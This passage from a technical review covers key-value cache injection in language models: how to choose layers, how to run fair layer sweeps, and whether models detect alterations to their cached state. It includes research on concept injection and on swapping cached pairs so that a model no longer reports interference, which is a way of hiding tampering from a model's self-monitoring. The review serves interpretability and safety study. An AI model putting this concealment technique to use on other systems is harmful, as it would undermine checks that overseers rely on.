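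Attention affects the choice of layers more than the bell curve does. For Llama models, Shi and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the curve and leaves attention alone to determine the choice. For Qwen and Falcon models, they set α to 0.8. In a 28-layer model, the curve then adds 0.2 to the score of layer 14 and 0.075 to that of layer 28, while attention can add up to 0.8.

The next table shows results on HotpotQA when the sender and receiver were identical. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Each pair of numbers gives the score with the layers KVComm selected, then the score with randomly selected layers.

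| Model | No passage | 30% of layers | 50% of layers | 70% of layers | Passage as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.70 |

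Sharing 70% of the layers worked almost as well as giving the receiver the text, except on Falcon. Sharing 30% was much less reliable, and on Qwen it was worse than sharing nothing. A passage that is present at only some layers can apparently disrupt a model's processing.

The ranking clearly helps when the system shares few layers. With 70% of layers shared, random choice scored higher than the ranking in 9 of 64 comparisons across eight model pairs and eight datasets, so Shi and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the ranking consistently beats random choice. All nine comparisons involved Llama models, and four involved Llama-3.1-8B. The choice matters less at 70% because any two selections of that size have at least 40% of all layers in common.

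Injecting into more layers doesn't always help either. With one pair of fine-tuned Falcon models, the score on a task that asks for a landmark's country fell from 0.46 to 0.40 and then to 0.19 as the share of layers rose from 30% to 70%.

Shi and colleagues tested depth more directly by sharing one unbroken block of layers. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, blocks from the middle worked best, and the scattered layers chosen by KVComm roughly matched the best block of the same size. They also compared sets of nine layers in Llama-3.2-3B and found that sets with more attention to the passage gave better answers. Middle layers may thus work well because they attend to the passage most, which would make depth only a rough guide to attention. But ranking layers by attention can mislead, because heads can give a lot of attention to key-value pairs that contribute nothing. Fu and colleagues instead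 let training open or close a gate at each layer.

### Searching the middle third

*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing one layer by testing each layer in the middle third of the model on a small validation set and keeping the best. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 11 to 21.

The rule comes from studies of reading. Wang and colleagues compared the internal vectors of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B with measures of how people's eyes move over a text, such as how long they rest on each word. The vectors matched these measures best in the middle third of the layers. The steering tests are better evidence, because this correlation doesn't show where an edit would work.

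In one test, Wang and colleagues made models less toxic by fine-tuning a second copy to write toxic text and moving the original away from it at one layer:

v′ = v − s(v_toxic − v)

The strength s grows with the difference between the two vectors, and a final step rescales v′ to the length of v. Each v is a head's weighted average of values, so the method changes the head's output without changing the cached keys and values.

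Injecting at the best middle layer reduced toxicity more than injecting at the last layer, by 2.9% in GPT-2 Large (layer 23 of 36) and 24% in Llama2-7B (layer 16 of 32). But several early layers of GPT-2 also worked well, and in Mistral-7B, layers 23 and 32 slightly outperformed the best middle layer, layer 15. Wang and colleagues still prefer Mistral's middle layers because results varied less from layer to layer there.

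The rule therefore tends to find a good layer but can miss the best one. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they trained a small adapter at one layer and report that the best layer always fell in the middle third. If they followed their own rule and searched only the middle third, this result can't support the rule. The best layer also varied with the task. In Llama2-7B, it was layer 13 for making the model toxic with a trained adapter and layer 16 for making it less toxic.

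### The depths compared

The table adds results for images, robots and facts. It includes SR-KI, which retrieves encoded facts, because the most important layer it found was much higher than those found in the other retrieval studies.

| System | Injected content | Best depth | Other depths tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value steering | A difference in coding style | Middle third | Yes, in thirds |
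| KVComm | A passage of text | Layers with most attention; middle blocks | Yes |
| CogSteer | A difference in toxicity | Layer 23 of 36 and 16 of 32; late in Mistral | Yes, layer by layer |
| KVInject | The source picture | Layers 30–45 of 60, chosen by eye | Yes, in quarters |
| TempoFit | Earlier camera frames | Selected middle layers | Yes, all layers and each half |
| SR-KI | Encoded facts | Layer 25 of 28 and 30 of 32 | Yes, layer by layer |
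| *Prometheus Mind* | One output word | Layer 35 of 36 | No, not for key-value pairs |

Five of the seven systems favour the middle layers, but their evidence isn't equally strong. Li and Ye chose their band of layers by eye, and Sun and colleagues don't specify theirs. In *Prometheus Mind*, Mark Wind describes layer 35 as "empirically tuned" and lists the lack of a theory for that choice among the paper's limitations.

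### Does the content have to arrive in time?

Timing could explain both the middle-layer and the late-layer results. Content that the model has to combine with the prompt must be injected before the layers that combine them, but a vector that already points towards an output word can be injected late because it needs no further processing.

If this account is right, content from a passage should stop working once the injection starts above a certain layer. That limit should be lower for tasks that require more steps after the model has read the content. An output-ready vector should work near the top and become less reliable lower down, where more layers can change it.

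The swap from Italy to France fits the first prediction well. So do Shi and colleagues' tests of inserting a passage's vectors at different layers, and the failure of value steering in the top third of the layers. *Prometheus Mind* fits the claim that an output-ready vector can be injected at a late layer. SR-KI may also fit it, because its training shaped the values to produce short answers, which could make them nearly output-ready. None of these studies tests the second prediction directly.

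Steering the early third of Llama did nothing useful even though it arrived in plenty of time, so timing alone doesn't explain why early edits often fail. A likely reason is that each layer reads only its own cached pairs. Suppose a 32-layer model reads the country's name at layers 16 to 20. Replacing the vector for "Italy" with one for "France" at layer 10 changes the word's keys and values at all the layers above, so the model reads "France". Editing only the cached pairs at layers 1 to 10 leaves "Italy" in place at layers 16 to 20, so the answer probably stays Rome. An edit to cached pairs therefore has to include the layers that read the content, which both early and late edits can miss.

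The results for late layers are hard to compare because the injections differ in strength. *Prometheus Mind* scales up its output row about 700-fold to match the length of the hidden state. A vector that long can make the model output a particular word even when injected at a late layer, whereas Pustovit's late edits may have been too weak to have any effect.

TempoFit's test also varies the number of layers. KVComm's comparison with random choice avoids this problem by using the same number in both conditions. Method is another confound, because the successes in late layers used trained values or output rows, while the results in middle layers came mostly from cached text, pictures or differences between examples. No study in the table injected both kinds of content into the same model.

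Low attention would also make late injection fail, even if the content arrived in time to be useful. An experiment could separate the two explanations. The model would answer "What is the capital of the country in the memory?", with either the keys and values of "France" or the output row for "Paris" as the memory. Researchers would inject each one in the middle layers and near the top, adjusting the keys so that λ is the same in all four conditions. If timing matters, "France" should work only in the middle, and "Paris" should work near the top. If "France" works equally well at both depths, low attention would better explain the earlier failures.

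### How to run a fair layer sweep

A fair sweep changes only the depth and gives every set of layers the same chance to succeed:

1. Split the questions into two groups. Use one to choose layers and strengths and the other to report results. Picking the best of several settings on the test questions makes it look better than it is. If eight sets of layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best would still appear about 3 points above the average.

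2. Compare blocks with the same number of layers, such as four neighbouring layers at a time, and list their numbers counting from the input. Include the full stack as a separate condition.

3. Tune the strength separately for each block, with the same number of attempts, and publish the whole curve. Record how much the injection changes the layer's output compared with the length of the residual stream, since the same multiplier can have very different effects at different depths.

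4. Run two cumulative sweeps as well. Start the injection at layer k and include everything above it, then include everything from the first layer up to k. The first shows how late the injection can start, and the second shows how far up it must reach.

5. Keep token positions the same in every condition. When KVComm skips a layer, it still leaves room for the missing passage in the position numbers. Removing that room changed one score from 0.46 to 0.26 and another from 0.45 to 0.65 in the same pair of models.

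6. Test many random sets of the same size. A chosen set should beat most of them, since some random sets will do well by luck.

7. At each block, measure λ and repeat the test with another question's content and with zeroed values, as for any new design.

8. Score the side effects along with the intended effect. For text, this means accuracy on unrelated questions and the share of broken answers. For pictures, it means checking by eye that the requested edit happened.

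9. Use enough questions to detect the expected difference. If two blocks disagree on 20% of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the gap between them by about 2 points.

10. Repeat the sweep on a second model family and a second kind of task. KVComm's layer rankings were similar for some pairs of datasets and different for others, so a block that suits one task may be a poor choice for the next.

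## Can a model tell that its cached state was altered?

Some models can detect changes to their earlier internal states better than chance, but the results depend heavily on the prompt. It is also unclear whether they detect the change itself, because an injected concept may just stay active in the cache and influence the answer as if the earlier text had been about it.

Some alterations are impossible to detect, since loading another prompt's full cache is the same as giving the model that prompt. A model can detect an alteration only if the altered key-value pairs conflict with something left unchanged, such as the same token's pairs at lower layers or a reply already in the cache.

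### Experiments at Anthropic

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice changes to their internal states. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's internal state as it was about to discuss bread and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never falsely claimed to detect one. But the injection continued while the model answered, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice changes to its cached states alone.

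Another experiment changed only earlier states. The model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. Adding the "bread" vector to the sentence's tokens, before the reply, made the model more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector to the later question had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depends partly on cached states from before the reply.

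G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, overwrote cached keys and values directly. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The model correctly answered no. After it had answered, they replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from a prompt of equal length asking the model to describe haggis. The model now reported that someone else had started its answer. The swap had this effect for all eight topics they tried, although its timing mattered for some.

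Swapping key-value pairs could also hide interference from the model. Starting the model's answer with "Haggis is" led it to report interference, but swapping in the pairs from the haggis prompt hid the change. Across five topics, the probability of reporting interference was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored in the cache. But the swapped key-value pairs also encode the request to describe haggis, so the model could have flagged an answer about another food because it didn't match the request. On either explanation, the model did not detect that its cache had changed and wrongly identified its answer as the error.

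### Injecting first and asking later

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an injection from its cache alone. They used a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

1. Run prefill on a fixed first turn, which explains the experiment and ends with a short preset reply. Meanwhile, add a concept vector to the residual stream at layers 21 to 42.
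2. Stop adding the vector but keep the cache.
3. Add a second message that asks whether the model detects an injected thought, and start its reply with "The answer is".
4. Read the probability that the next word is "yes".

The text is identical with and without the injection, so the injection can affect the answer only through the first turn's cached keys and values.

Unlike cache steering, this intervention alters the residual stream during prefill, so it also changes the key-value pairs above layer 42, where the experiment added nothing. The pairs in the lowest layers stay the same, so they may conflict with the changed pairs in a way the model could detect.

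When the model had only a description of the experiment, its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how later tokens can access earlier states through the cache, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. False positives therefore rose by only 0.6 percentage points, though "no" was still the more likely answer on average even with an injection. The document was part of the first turn, so it also increased the number of tokens whose cached states could be altered. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question, which suggests that the document's content mattered.

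The model didn't need an accurate description of the injection to detect it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the probability of a correct answer with and without an injection, is 50% for guessing. It was 70% with the accurate description and the explanatory document. Falsely telling the model that its weights had been fine-tuned gave 84% with the same document. Asking whether some concept seemed particularly salient gave 68% with no document and 84% with the filler text. A correct "yes" therefore doesn't show that the model knows what kind of change was made.

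### Which concept was it?

In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much its choices revealed about the injection using mutual information, in bits:

I = Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) log₂( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) )

Here i is the injected concept and j is the model's choice. Suppose the two concepts are cats and music, injected equally often. Choices that are always right carry 1 bit of information about the injected concept, choices unrelated to the injection carry 0, and choices that are right 90% of the time carry 0.53. With nine concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

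With the accurate description, the choices carried 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. The highest result among 24 prompts, 1.66 bits, came from a poetic question about concepts that "echo", paired with a text on human introspection. Yet the model's yes-or-no answers with that prompt were no better than chance. Information about a concept can evidently be present without helping the model detect the injection.

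The results varied between concepts. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model almost always picked "programming" and "truth" when they were the injected concepts, but those two also made up 75% of all its choices. It picked "cats" and "bread" less than 1% of the time when they were correct. The figures also come from layer 62 rather than the model's final output, and they exclude the "no injection" option. They show that the altered cache carries some information about the concept, but not that the model would name it.

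### Reading the layers before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read an intermediate layer. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the output matrix, which the model normally uses only after the last layer. This gives a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped there.

The injection ended at layer 42, but its effect on the probability of "yes" appeared only near layer 48. The gap between runs with and without the injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" with the injection approached 100%. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. This gap is better evidence than the near-100% probability. The model was not trained to stop at layer 60, and the remaining layers can still change the prediction, so that probability is not a hidden final answer.

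Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, before falling in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

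*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the late weakening. In Gemma 3 27B, they found early signals that respond to an injection and suppress later signals that favour answering "no" by default. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse requests or deny having internal states may therefore make it less likely to report an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this plausible for their model but have not tested it.

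### Could any disturbance produce a "yes"?

Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The vector's length alone therefore can't explain the effect. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that vectors of equal length need not disrupt the model equally. A random vector might affect the later layers less.

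Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is a weak control, because the probabilities start so close to 0% or 100% that even a large change in the odds would barely move them. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82, but the same multiplication would raise 0.001% to only 0.08%.

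Questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. For these, "yes" started near 50% on average and moved by at most 8.0 points, although an equally strong push could have raised it to 99%. So the injection did not push every answer towards "yes" with the same force.

The injection shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, though not with the explanatory document, these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. Some of the apparent detection may therefore come from the injection making uncertain answers less stable.

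### Results in other models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy with the accurate description of the injection:

| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document helped both Qwen models but hurt Llama, raising its false positive rate to 97%. Llama's accuracy of 37.9% implies that it output "yes" about 73% of the time with an injection, so the injection made "yes" less likely. The signal weakened in the final layers of all three models.

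Results from smaller models are mostly negative. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the scores of "yes" and "no" in Llama-3.1-8B and found that stronger injections made the model more biased towards "yes" in general, not more sensitive to the injection. Ferrara tested several kinds of internal edit on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. This is the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance.

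The models' internal activity still contained information about the edits. In the two models where Ferrara tested this, a simple classifier detected the edits from that activity with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report edits correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. The models therefore failed to turn the internal signal into a correct answer. Differences in model size, prompts and edits could explain why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results.

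### Recognising a change or responding to a concept?

The introspective reading is that the model detects that its earlier state was altered and reports this. A simpler reading is that the injection leaves a concept active in the cache, and the model says "yes" because that concept seems salient. The success of the question about salience fits the simpler reading well, since "yes" would be correct even if the model had no information about why the concept stood out. The simpler reading can also explain the numbered-list results, because an active concept could match its entry in the list.

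But salience alone doesn't explain every result. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the injected concept had been salient, wrong guesses should have been related to it. They suggest that the model detects something unusual without identifying the concept.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, also found evidence against pure salience. They added a concept vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Average accuracy across three models ranged from 44% to 66%, while guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Accuracy was low when they instead wrote the concept's word at that position, so the concept's presence in the text was not enough to produce this result. The scores are probably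 higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the test used the 300 that had worked best in calibration.

They traced these reports to two groups of attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports a change. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select the position. This second group mainly reads the token immediately after the altered one, so the model can locate a change from its effect on that token's cached keys and values.

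A model could detect that something is unusual without recognising an internal change. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by telling models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections, often called this an injection too. Even when they could answer that the prompt was responsible, they could not reliably tell the two apart. The real injections altered the tokens of the question itself, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tried the test on an altered earlier turn.

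The decisive test would be to make the same concept equally strong in the cache, once by injection and once through ordinary text, then ask the model which had happened. If it reported an injection equally often in both cases, salience would be enough to explain its answers, but if it could distinguish them, it would have to be using something about the alteration itself. Singh and colleagues caution that even this would not prove self-monitoring, because a simple rule that flags unusually large internal vectors could also pass the test. Researchers would therefore also need to match the size of the vectors and find out which parts of the model produce the answer.
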